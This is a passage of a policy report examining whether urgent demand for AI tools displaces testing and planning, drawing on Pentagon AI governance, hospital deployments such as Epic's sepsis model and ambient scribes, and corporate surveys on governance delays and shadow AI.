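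Nothing made public since June shows whether the committee has formed or met. If the members first meet in December, they will have about two months to forecast the course of AI and write a policy for it before their report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. The Pentagon might still deliver the report on time by using AI to write it, as it has boasted of doing with other reports that Congress requires.

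Even if everything is on schedule, the Deputy Secretary hears about the speed of current projects every month and about future systems once a quarter. The monthly reports include numbers and rankings, and the project leaders have an interest in keeping his attention.

An amendment to the next defense bill, which a member submitted to the House Rules Committee in June, would make the CDAO responsible for preparing for artificial general intelligence. It is uncertain whether the House adopted the amendment. One advantage would be that people who field current models learn early what newer ones can do. But Hegseth has told the CDAO to act as a "Wartime CDAO", and its leaders, who are already held accountable for speed every month, would also have to plan for distant systems. The Senate committee's provisions on autonomous weapons, by contrast, require no forecast, because they set conditions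 that any future weapon must meet, such as having a means of shutting it down.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon is moving quickly because it considers delay the greater danger. Hegseth regards military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and thinks the side that learns fastest will win. In NSPM-11, Trump added that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and let the military depend on single suppliers, while rivals fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also complains of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology.

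Past delays support the case for meeting urgent user demand quickly. Marines died in Humvees while their request for mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) sat unprocessed, and the Army spent years resisting software that its analysts in Afghanistan wanted. Delay also harms people, and they are harder to count than the people harmed by a faulty tool.

The argument is stronger for some tools than for others. If a chatbot writes a poor award citation, somebody can fix it. But one of the seven projects is to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it, where a mistake may be permanent. Hegseth's memo applies the same preference for speed to both kinds of tool.

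The argument also applies only to checks on present systems, because planning for future ones does not delay any tool that users are waiting for. Good planning might even help with the 30-day rule, because time spent writing a test before a model's release does not count against the 30 days.

People who know the Pentagon well often find it slower and more cautious than outsiders imagine. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, describes a department with impressive AI pilot projects that it cannot expand. He thinks a false choice about faster adoption has made the problem worse. Commanders also have a practical reason to be careful, since an unreliable weapon endangers their own troops. ChatGPT reached military users only after months of security testing, despite the 30-day rule. Nine of the ten components in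 GAO's survey had at least begun to set up oversight.

An institution can be too slow for its users, though, and still do too little to protect them. Fortune (2026) reported a Brookings analysis that attributed slow AI adoption in federal agencies to a risk-averse culture, staff shortages, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust. Of these causes, only the risk-averse culture is a useful kind of caution. A purchase can take a year to contract and then get eight weeks of testing, as some urgent equipment did in Afghanistan.

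### Which findings pass the counterfactual test

The test is whether the lost work would have gone ahead with weaker demand, and the order of events rules out a good deal:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Responsible AI council stops meeting |
| February 28, 2025 | Hegseth freezes civilian hiring |
| May 2025 | Hegseth orders cuts to the test office |
| August 2025 | Council meets again, and the CDAO moves under a new boss |
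| January 9, 2026 | AI strategy |
| February 28, 2026 | War with Iran begins |
| April 1, 2026 | Deadline for the Futures Steering Committee |
| June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 |

Urgent user demand most clearly fails to explain the cuts to the test office. Hegseth ordered them nine months before the war, citing savings and efficiency, and there is no visible sign that troops' requests for AI played a part. If anything, the cuts affected how the demand was met, because fewer independent testers were left to examine what the troops received when demand did surge.

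The council stopped meeting before both the strategy and the war. If officials described their reasons accurately, other governance work displaced the council's. Demand may have played a small part, since staff who were already trying chatbots needed the guidance that the toolkit was meant to provide. But the administration also changed midway through the gap. The council's return doesn't show that demand had eased, either. It resumed in the month of the CDAO's reorganization, while GAO's auditors were at work, and either the reorganization or the audit could have prompted a meeting.

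The hiring freeze is a strong rival explanation for the seven empty posts. Army Times (2026) quotes Hegseth's order that nobody could fill a vacant civilian post without his approval. The posts had existed since 2023, however, so the freeze cannot account for any that stayed empty throughout 2024. GAO's count comes from a single month and doesn't show when people left the posts or whether anyone ever held them. Comparing them with the CDAO's other vacancies would help explain why they were empty. If the office filled its AI adoption jobs during the freeze and left the Responsible AI jobs empty, its leaders chose between them. That choice would reflect user demand only if they made it because units were pressing them for tools. The Pentagon is poorly prepared to explain the vacancies, because GAO also found that it had no plan to study the effects of its workforce cuts.

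Completion dates for the 35 finished lines of effort, which CDAO records presumably show, could help explain why the other 29 are incomplete. If the pace dropped after January 2026, the strategy is the more likely cause. If it dropped only in March, the war is more likely. If it had been slow since 2022, neither explains much.

The strategy and NSPM-11 are orders, and their stated reasons are mostly about rivals and bureaucracy. Hegseth would probably have issued the same strategy even if the troops had been indifferent to AI. But by tying funding to use, he gave users more influence over what happens next. From 2026 onward, a popular tool can draw money away from work that has no users, even if no leader intends that.

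The urgent-need waiver is so far only a way checks could be displaced. Waivers could become good evidence, because the Pentagon must now tell Congress the reason for each one within 30 days. If they cluster in months of heavy fighting and come from commands in combat, users are driving them, whereas an even spread across the year would mean the exception has become routine.

By contrast, demand for Maven was urgent, came from people doing the work, and rose sharply within a known month. But there is no record of any planning or testing that the surge displaced.

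The Futures Steering Committee is the best candidate for a case where urgent demand displaced planning. Its deadline fell on the 33rd day of the war, when the Deputy Secretary and the vice chiefs likely had more urgent work, so a missed deadline would be consistent with displacement. The same law also required a team to assess AI models already in use, which offers a comparison. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, that team was due by June 1. If both were late, the Pentagon may simply be late with whatever Congress asks for. If only the committee was late, planning for future systems was displaced more easily than checks on present ones. The comparison slightly favors the team, which had two more months to prepare, so it would also be useful to check whether similar committees met their deadlines in peacetime.

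## Studies of AI tools deployed in hospitals

Hospitals have better evidence than armies about whether a tool works, because researchers can compare its predictions with what happened to each patient. The demand is also easier to trace. A doctor who types notes every evening wants software to type them for her, even if nobody orders her to use it. But most of the research is about checking present systems.

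### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had adequately evaluated it.

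In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model flagged 33 percent of the patients who had sepsis, a measure called *sensitivity*. It flagged 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

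Doctors had already spotted most of the patients the model correctly flagged. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert could have helped.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful at the bedside.

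The Michigan test needed only old records and the model's scores, so any large hospital with a few statisticians could have done it years earlier. Few did, perhaps partly because demand for sepsis warnings was urgent and partly because the model came from a supplier the hospitals already trusted with their records. No hospital is known to have planned a test and then dropped it because doctors were impatient, so the case shows that a check was missing but not that urgent demand displaced it.

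Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version still produced 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

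Outside testing has not become faster. The Michigan study came three years after the first version was released, and the first test of the second version at several health systems came about four years after its release.

### From request to routine use

Emergency doctors or a sepsis committee may ask for earlier warnings of sepsis, but often the supplier of the hospital's records system already offers a model. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 80 percent of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their records system. Adoption therefore depends partly on what suppliers make easy.

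Responsibility for evaluating the tool is usually shared. Two-thirds of these hospitals had a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60 percent held department leaders accountable, and a quarter named four different bodies. More reviewers might catch more problems, but Rasmussen warned that in this kind of arrangement each group relaxes because it trusts another to be checking.

In local validation, staff first adjust the model to the hospital's own past patients and choose the score at which it will raise an alert. To catch 60 percent of sepsis patients, the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, on a scale of 0 to 100. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Staff also have to look for patients the model can't score reliably. The new version needs a blood count to score patients reliably in their first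 hour, but at Michigan 30 percent of sepsis patients had met the definition of sepsis by the end of that hour and still had no count.

Ideally the hospital then runs the model and records its scores without showing them to anyone. Once alerts go live, somebody has to decide who responds and how often the system may repeat an alert. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, advises hospitals to compare a tool's performance in use with the supplier's figures and to give staff a way to report errors that involve AI.

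Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Instead, the sites switched to the new version and ran the old one in the background. This weakens the comparison, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the distortion was probably small.

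This is the clearest case in the hospital research of clinical need preventing a test. The researchers knew which test they wanted, and they knew that the hospitals' dependence on the tool, rather than hurry, kept them from running it. The hospitals had built their routines around the first version before they knew how poor it was, which is the later half of Collingridge's dilemma.

### Prediction tools for COVID-19

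In early 2020 doctors were short of beds and ventilators, and they badly needed to know which patients would get worse. The review *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* found 66 models by April 7. A later update listed 784, according to *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*.

Few models for predicting deaths from COVID-19 were any good. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* reports that in July 2020 every such model in the review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. For example, some teams left out patients who were still in the hospital, whose outcomes they did not yet know. A group that wanted to test models in low- and middle-income countries started with 144 candidates and could test four. It excluded 94 because the hospitals' data lacked the necessary measurements, and 11 because nobody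 would supply the full model.

Researchers put far more effort into building new models than into testing existing ones. Urgency only partly explains this, because journals and funders also reward novelty when demand is not urgent.

Dozens of hospitals also repurposed Epic's deterioration index, a general warning score from before the pandemic, for COVID-19 patients without knowing whether it worked in these patients. When Michigan researchers tested it on 392 of them, it performed reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.79, much higher than the sepsis model's.

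Like the military, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had an emergency route for urgent needs. An emergency authorization requires only that a product *may* be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. In June 2020 the FDA authorized CLEWICU, which predicts respiratory failure in intensive care, by this route. The maker obtained ordinary clearance the following year. Emergency authorizations lapse when the emergency ends, which gives companies that want to keep selling a reason to go through the full review, but hospitals that adopted the deterioration index on their own authority had no such deadline.

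Proper testing was possible even in the emergency. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in March 2020 and showed by June that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. It moved that fast partly because Britain already had research nurses in its hospitals and a national system for running trials, whereas nothing similar existed for prediction models.

### How many hospitals test their models

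The newest national figures on testing come from a 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed. They cover hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did no testing. Most hospitals that did not report a check answered "don't know", even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. Some Pentagon components gave the same answer when GAO asked about monitoring.

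Testing increased along with use. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals with predictive AI rose from 66 to 71 percent. Among those hospitals, the share that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 63 to 71 percent, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent. If growing demand were crowding out checks, one would expect these shares to fall. But only about half of hospitals responded, and a hospital that tested a model once, years ago, could still answer yes.

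In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey to ask whether hospitals that tested their predictive models adopted generative AI sooner. They compared hospitals already using it with those that planned to within a year. Hospitals that did all three checks on most of their models were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than hospitals that did only one.

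Hospitals that did all three checks were slower to adopt generative AI, but not by much. Before adjustment for other differences, 80 percent of them were using it or planned to within a year, against 79 percent of hospitals that did only one check. If the more careful hospitals kept to their plans, the delay was about a year. Staff demand doesn't seem to have overridden their caution, though a survey taken at one time can't show cause.

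Money and suppliers explain much of the pattern. Large hospitals and members of hospital chains were more likely both to use models and to test them. Hospitals that already had predictive AI from the supplier of their patient records system were 22 percentage points more likely to be early users of generative AI than those that relied only on other sources. A small rural hospital that does no testing may lack a statistician, even if its doctors are willing to wait for results.

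### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. It addresses the harm that charting does to clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31 percent spent more than six hours a week on charts after their shifts. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites a finding that 75 percent of providers say electronic records contribute to symptoms of burnout.

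By 2025, 73 percent of US hospitals used AI scribes and 77 percent used generative AI of some kind, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Use of generative AI built into the records system, the only kind counted in 2024, nearly doubled from 32 percent of hospitals that year to 61 percent in 2025, which is very fast for a hospital technology. These figures don't show how many doctors in each hospital had a scribe.

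Estimates of the benefit depend heavily on how researchers measured it:

| Type of study | Main result |
|---|---|
| Simulated primary care visits | 69% less time on documentation |
| Before-and-after study at several centers, with no control group | Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days |
| Randomized trial with 238 physicians and two products | 9.5% less time on notes with one product; lower task load with both |
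| Randomized rollout in stages | Less exhaustion and disengagement |

The simulation in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* produced a saving seven times as large as the best result in the 238-physician trial, partly because physicians in the trial used their scribe for only about a third of visits. The before-and-after study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, probably overstates the effect on burnout, because people often sign up for help when they feel worst and would have felt somewhat better anyway.

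The randomized trial compared the AI scribes DAX Copilot and Nabla with usual care. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 13 studies of scribes, reports that physicians' scores on a task-load scale that runs to 400 fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Yet only Nabla clearly saved time. Physicians may value not having to type and listen at once, even if they finish no earlier. They also knew whether they had a scribe, and people who get a tool they wanted tend to report feeling better.

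Across the review's pooled studies of documentation time, the average saving was 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. Most of the research concerned two products, so it may not apply to cheaper rivals.

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports that in one randomized trial, AI scribes produced clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct. The trials are too small and short to establish how many such errors remain in the notes that tired doctors sign, which is what hospitals most need to know. They also do not show whether patients end up healthier, or whether doctors who no longer write their own notes think less carefully about the patient.

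It is also unclear who will benefit from the time that scribes save. In the before-and-after study, clinicians became more willing to add urgent patients to their schedules. That helps those patients, but if a hospital fills all the saved time with more visits, its doctors will soon be tired again. Everson and colleagues think hospitals adopted generative AI partly because they expected it to let them see more patients. Almost half of hospitals also use AI to suggest billing codes, so administrators may want scribes for reasons largely unrelated to burnout.

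Most hospitals with AI scribes had adopted them before journals published the first large randomized trials in late 2025. Waiting for those trials would have left many doctors typing at night for another year or two. But hospitals could usually have studied the scribes while rolling them out, because they hand out licenses and train staff in batches. They can draw lots to decide which clinics go first and compare early clinics with later ones, as the staged trial did. This requires some planning and a statistician but need not delay the rollout.

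### Clinicians' use of unapproved tools

Shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved, is good evidence of demand because nobody orders staff to use them. The lack of approval also makes this use hard to measure, in hospitals as in other workplaces.

The best-known US figures on unapproved AI use in hospitals come from Wolters Kluwer, a vendor of clinical reference software with AI features. It surveyed more than 500 hospital staff and administrators in late 2025. About 40 percent said they knew of colleagues using unapproved AI, and nearly 20 percent said they had used it themselves. Because Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools, it has an interest in making unapproved ones look common and dangerous. But staff may hesitate to admit breaking a rule, which would make the second figure too low.

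Independent surveys usually measure whether doctors use AI, but not whether they have permission to use it. *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* (Topol) cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors, in which 72 percent used generative AI for at least one purpose and 35 percent used it for direct patient care. Some of these doctors were surely using tools their hospitals had bought.

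In June 2025, NHS England, which runs England's health service, warned its organizations that clinicians were widely using AI scribes that did not meet its standards. It had published guidance on scribes only two months earlier.

Shadow AI, the use of tools a hospital hasn't approved, complicates the argument for caution. If a hospital takes a year to approve an AI scribe, some of its doctors will paste patients' details into a public chatbot in the meantime. A quick approval with modest testing could be safer than a slow one with thorough testing. This argument is strongest for scribes, because any doctor can use a phone instead, and weak for a sepsis model, because no doctor could set one up alone.

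Clinicians also want AI tools to be checked for safety. HIT Consultant reports that 88 percent of physicians in the same association's polling said robust safety validation was important to wider adoption, so a hospital that skips testing to please its doctors may not be giving them what they want.

### Evidence of benefit and the cost of waiting

Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that hospitals are adopting AI faster than anyone can show that it helps patients. According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), they argue that researchers measure a tool's accuracy, or whether clinicians like it, but seldom whether patients get better. A model can read a scan correctly without affecting the patient's care if the doctor ignores it or would have reached the same conclusion. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* reports that they also think research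 funding may favor novelty over evidence of clinical impact. Wiens still thinks AI could do a lot of good in medicine.

Even the 2026 study of the new version of the sepsis model did not measure whether it reduced deaths, although hospitals had begun using the first version eight years earlier.

The main reply is that patients also die when hospitals wait to adopt a tool that works. At the University of California, San Diego, deaths from sepsis fell by about 17 percent after two emergency departments began using a different model, COMPOSER. The study only compared deaths before and after the change, so something else may have helped. If the effect is real, each year of delay at other hospitals meant deaths they could have prevented. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) finds the evidence more consistent for prediction than for diagnostic reasoning, where models tend to settle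 on one answer even when a case is ambiguous. Demanding the same proof for every kind of medical AI would therefore delay some good tools unnecessarily.

A second reply is that hospitals learn to govern AI by using it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) describes 18 months at a large hospital in Hebei, China, where patients completed more than 24,000 conversations with a system that takes their medical history before a visit. The hospital suspended one of its AI services because nobody had decided who could approve an update. Without a live system, a committee might have overlooked that problem for years.

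This is a single case study by members of the hospital's own staff, who did not measure whether patients benefited. Their recommendations are more cautious than "learning by doing" suggests, because they want hospitals to settle regulatory approval and accountability before a tool goes live. They mostly learned from use how to coordinate departments and manage changes.

Both sides could accept a rule based on how easily someone can notice and undo a mistake. Doctors can catch errors in a draft note before signing it, so a hospital can reasonably start using a note-drafting tool early and measure its performance as it goes. When a model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, nothing alerts staff to the mistake, so a hospital has to look for errors before it relies on the model's alerts.

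### Planning for tools that change or act alone

The FDA has a formal way to plan for medical AI that will change. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly alters a medical device must apply to the agency again. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, so that later changes within the plan need no new application. The agency issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

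- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve before release
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

For example, the maker of a sepsis detector could plan to retrain it every six months on data from recent patients. The protocol might require the new version to match the old one's sensitivity on records that neither version had seen, and require the company to restore the old version if false alarms rose after release.

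User demand gives manufacturers a commercial reason to do this planning, because a company that thinks through its changes in advance can deliver them sooner.

But the plan covers only changes that a manufacturer can specify and test, and the device must keep its intended use. A company could not use a plan to turn a program that flags suspicious scans into an agent that orders biopsies. The plans also don't cover most of the tools that hospitals have adopted fastest. Congress excluded administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, so ordinary AI scribes generally fall outside FDA review. A scribe's supplier can replace the underlying language model whenever the contract allows, so a hospital may be using a different model within months of testing the scribe.

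The FDA narrowed its review further in its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support. The 2016 law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can examine the basis for the advice and don't have to rely on it. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

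That change makes it easier to deploy current tools, but the exemption still depends on a clinician who can judge the advice. Software that acts without one should therefore lose the exemption and be reviewed again. But a clinician can be present without really judging the advice. A doctor with 30 recommendations to review in an hour may approve them all, and the software would in practice be acting alone, even though it still legally qualified for the exemption.

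Regulators have dealt with a few tools that act alone. In 2018 the FDA authorized a system, now called LumineticsCore, that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It does one narrow task, and its maker tested it on 900 patients before authorization. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may handle that class alone. Both regulators were responding to a company with a product ready for use, so neither case shows much planning for systems that nobody has yet offered.

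ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health research, announced its ADVOCATE program in January 2026. The program aims to develop an AI agent that can manage care for people with heart disease, and it also funds a second agent to supervise the first. ARPA-H can include oversight from the start partly because it has no patients waiting for the result.

Hospitals show much less sign of such planning. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. Its standards cover governance, data, bias, monitoring and training, nearly all of which concern tools already in use. The 2025 national survey asked about 16 specific uses of AI, but its AI questions did not cover plans for systems that would act without a clinician. Hospitals may be planning more than anyone has recorded.

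AHRQ suggests that hospitals learn from aviation. Autopilots turned pilots into supervisors, who sometimes missed warnings and lost their manual skills until airlines changed their training. Hospitals could likewise practice working without AI and decide in advance who may switch a tool off. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study could not do without their alerts even for a test, so they would have had trouble coping if the supplier had withdrawn the model.

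## Surveys of companies adopting AI

Researchers who study hospital AI have mostly measured whether staff tested a tool, and have much less often studied who was pressing them to hurry. Several firms have surveyed managers about that pressure, but nobody checked the answers against what the managers' companies did.

### Pressure to approve and ship

Gradient Flow, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked about pressure most directly in its 2025 AI Governance Survey. Between February 14 and May 29, 2025, it recruited 351 people through newsletters, partner companies and online advertising, and it analyzed answers from the 316 whose organizations had some interest in generative AI. When asked what held back AI governance, 45 percent cited "the prioritization of speed to market over governance concerns", as did 56 percent of technical leaders, from engineering managers up to top executives.

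Speed was the most frequently cited obstacle, at 45 percent, while 34 percent cited a lack of budget and 33 percent a lack of knowledge. These figures total more than 100 percent, so respondents could evidently pick several obstacles, and speed may be the main one for far fewer than 45 percent. Gradient Flow concluded that nearly half "admit to prioritizing speed over safety". Its data don't establish that, because a manager who names an obstacle may have overcome it. Only 30 percent of the organizations had generative AI in production.

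The differences between companies suggest that size and money affect AI governance more than time pressure does. Only 36 percent of small companies had a person or office in charge of AI governance, compared with 62 percent of large ones. Small and large companies cited speed about as often (54 and 49 percent), so time pressure can't explain much of that gap.

The survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, sells AI governance to health care organizations. Its press release, *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), dates the fieldwork to April and May only.

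Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports a much larger survey of 3,700 business and IT decision makers, 67 percent of whom had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said their organization had gone ahead to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. IT Brief New Zealand's *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (2026) describes the question as covering AI with "potential security or compliance risks", which fits almost any software. The 67 percent may also include managers who felt pressure but resisted it.

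### Reviews that hold up projects

Other surveys suggest that reviewers often delay or restrict AI projects. In *The State of AI Friction* (2026), Steffen reports on a survey of 152 IT and security leaders, conducted in April 2026 for Protegrity, a data protection company. In it, 82.9 percent agreed that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects before launch. Among the 126 with delays, the median delay was one to three months, and 29 percent reported four months or more. Over 80 percent had at least occasionally restricted what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could do at launch because of security concerns.

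People tend to agree with survey statements, and a respondent could agree with this one because of a single late project. But the result is consistent with other survey results. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) reports that 48 percent of technology firms blamed governance or compliance barriers for some of their AI's underperformance.

Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* (2026) draws on a survey of 100 leaders and 100 hands-on practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of the practitioners, 75 percent said that AI systems reach production within defined governance processes. The other 25 percent include both people who work around governance and people who only find it slow. Eighty-one percent said that reducing risk takes priority when governance and delivery conflict.

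The same practitioners described a more flexible process when asked what they do about delays. Forty-five percent put exceptions or temporary controls in place, 31 percent reduce the project's scope, 19 percent pause, and 5 percent carry on with the risk unresolved.

A single project can fit both descriptions. Suppose a sales team wants an agent that emails customers by March. The security office takes until May, then approves a version that only drafts emails, under a temporary exception for customer data. The head of security could truthfully report pressure, a delay, a defined process and a restricted agent. Reviewers probably feel the most pressure when they are delaying a project, because nobody needs to pressure an office that approves everything immediately.

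Even successful reviews could displace planning for future AI. A security office that spends every week reviewing this month's agents has no time to prepare for next year's. Neither Steffen nor Zapier reports what reviewers would otherwise have done with their time.

### What academic studies add

Academic research can replace some of this vendor data. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build or manage AI in companies. In studies from 2019 to 2022, individuals often improvised fairness testing, if they did it at all. Since 2023, researchers have more often found regular procedures and specialist jobs. Some companies count documentation toward employees' performance targets.

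These improvements came during the rush to adopt generative AI, which is evidence against the simple view that demand crowds out checks. Practitioners still reported too little training and support, and had trouble keeping documentation up to date as models changed quickly. Most of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 people, so they can't show how common these improvements and problems are. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI.

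The number of AI governance roles is growing too, by 17 percent in a year according to a McKinsey survey cited in IAPP's *A view from DC*. If companies' use of AI grew faster than that, each specialist now has more to check.

### Shadow AI

Some employees avoid review altogether by using shadow AI, which is as good a sign of demand in offices as it is among clinicians.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 58 percent used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 44 percent admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Free public tools were more common (70 percent) than tools provided by employers (42 percent). Only 40 percent said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust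 of AI remains a critical challenge*. Some of the workers who broke policies were therefore probably breaking general rules on confidential data, at workplaces that had no AI review to avoid.

Security companies can measure use directly:

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Netskope, a year earlier | Generative AI users with personal accounts | 78% |
| Netskope, end of 2025 | Generative AI users with personal accounts | 47% |
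| Netskope's *An AI Reality Check* | All users who bypass approved tools in a week | 12% |
| Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) | AI conversations through personal accounts | 47% |

The number of people using personal accounts probably rose by about 80 percent, even though their share of generative AI users fell from 78 to 47 percent, because the number of generative AI users in the average organization tripled over the same year. Akamai also found that 14 percent of conversations under company email addresses used personal subscriptions, so about 55 percent of all conversations were outside company licenses.

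None of these figures measures shadow AI exactly, because some employers allow personal accounts and monitoring software can't see an employee's own phone or laptop. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) includes interviews with three blind or low-vision software professionals who got around a total ban on AI by using it on their own laptops. One participant had to choose between breaking the rules and being slower than colleagues. Another, whose company allowed some models, kept the description of a useful application vague for fear that the company would restrict it.

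Many people in the industry blame slow review for employees' use of unapproved AI tools. In Zapier's report, the chief executive of WordPress VIP says that a process teams avoid is too slow or too far from reality. Netskope's data offer some support: use of personal accounts fell as the share of users with company-managed accounts rose from 25 to 62 percent. Only about one in seven people with a managed account also used a personal one, so most people with an approved tool apparently stuck to it.

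This shows that providing a tool helps, but it doesn't show that faster review would. A company may lack an approved chatbot because it won't pay for licenses rather than because review is slow. The delays in Steffen's survey were also in projects that companies were building, whereas much shadow AI is ordinary chatbot use. A better test would compare how long companies take to approve a tool with how much their staff use personal accounts.

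Dealing with shadow AI could also take time away from planning. The average organization in Netskope's data recorded 223 incidents a month in which employees sent data to AI tools against its policies. If each incident took half an hour to investigate, the investigations would take up about two-thirds of one person's working month.

### Thirteen federal purchases

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO-26-107859, 2026), a GAO audit, provides a check that depends less on opinion than surveys do. It covers 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. Auditors interviewed officials and also read the agencies' policies and 44 contracts and agreements. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample.

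None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons for later purchases. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, because it added too little to justify its cost. The department did not document what it had learned, even though it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage confused different types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for other offices that might use the same contract.

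Officials said they had not collected lessons because no policy required it, and GAO read the policies and confirmed that none did. This explanation is simpler than urgent demand. It also fits the retired system, which had no users waiting for it, though the staff may have been busy with other work. The agencies have now agreed to require the collection of lessons. If they start collecting them while demand for AI is still high, the missing requirement was probably the main problem.

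Haste weakened checks on two of the systems. FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, but negotiating a new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines. It used an existing contract, which did not let it require further testing from the vendor after the award. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, and they later added performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

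Neither case clearly shows pressure from users. FEMA's deadlines may have come from its managers, and Maven had powerful sponsors from the start. The audit also supports the complaint that institutions neglect current users, since leaders at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract could take two years to award.

### Questions about future AI

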